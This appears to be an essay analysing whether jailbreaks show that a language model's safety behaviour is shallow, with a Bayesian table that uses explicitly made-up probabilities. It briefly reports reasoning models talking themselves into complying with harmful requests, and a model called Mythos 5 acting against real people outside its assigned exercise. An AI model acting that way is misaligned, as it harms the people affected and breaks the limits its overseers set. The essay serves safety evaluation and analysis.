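Belrose and Pope have a good answer to the fear that a jailbroken model is pursuing its own goal. The model does what the user asked, so its compliance is hardly a sign of a hidden goal. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical response to their essay, concedes that people who worry about existential risk weren't using jailbreaks as an argument. The later LessWrong post does use jailbreaks as an argument, but its evidence for narrow proxies doesn't show that the model has a rival objective.

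But Belrose and Pope's answer doesn't support a developer's claim that its model has deep values. If a model's behavior depends on whoever influenced it last, the model has no firm disposition to refuse harm. Jailbreaks can therefore be evidence that a model's safety behavior is shallow even if, as Belrose and Pope argue, they don't show an AI escaping human control.

Their reply applies to almost every jailbreak, since a user has to start one, but not to failures without an attacker. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training in mathematics or coding, reasoning models generated innocent explanations for harmful requests that nobody had disguised, and then complied. The reply applies even less to misconduct that no user wanted, such as Mythos 5's actions against real people or organizations outside its assigned exercise.

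### Why failure and success count differently

The LessWrong post treats current jailbreaks as real evidence against alignment by default, but a future without jailbreaks as only weak evidence for it, because solving a problem after years of trial and error is different from finding it easy in the first place.

This is reasonable for a claim about how easy alignment is, because later success doesn't change how hard it was to achieve. A claim about one model's values is different, since a developer might work for years and end up with a model that has a deep disposition to refuse. Whether failure is still more informative than success depends on how often models with deep and shallow dispositions to refuse would each resist attack. The table gives three examples with made-up probabilities.

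| What testers attack | Chance of an easy jailbreak if deep | Chance if shallow | An easy jailbreak favors shallow by | Resistance favors deep by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded system | 5% | 60% | 12 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Bare model | 5% | 85% | 17 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Guarded system, if deep models are easy to deceive | 50% | 60% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |

For the first guarded system, an easy jailbreak is strong evidence that the model's safety behavior is shallow, because a model with deep safety behavior would rarely have one. Resistance to jailbreaks is weaker evidence of depth, because filters and repairs also protect many shallow models. Resistance becomes more informative once testers remove the filters.

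The deception argument describes the situation in the last row. If good values don't protect a model from tricks, neither a jailbreak nor the lack of one reveals much about its values. A developer who dismisses easy jailbreaks on these grounds can't consistently cite resistance to jailbreaks as proof of good values.

The asymmetry doesn't bias the result against deep values. With the first row's numbers, someone who initially thinks depth is 50% likely would lower that to about 8% after an easy jailbreak and raise it to about 70% after resistance. But they should expect resistance about twice as often as an easy jailbreak, so the increases and decreases average out to zero.

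Real models' safety behavior can also fall between deep and shallow. Another commenter on the post prefers to call jailbreaks evidence of imperfect alignment, and asks how badly a model fails and in which contexts. An easy jailbreak confined to one minor kind of harm would therefore count much less against a model than one that works on weapons, hacking and violence. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, many of which worked in three or more domains, and none for Claude Fable 5. By that standard, the Grok result is stronger evidence about Grok's values than the Claude result is about Claude's.
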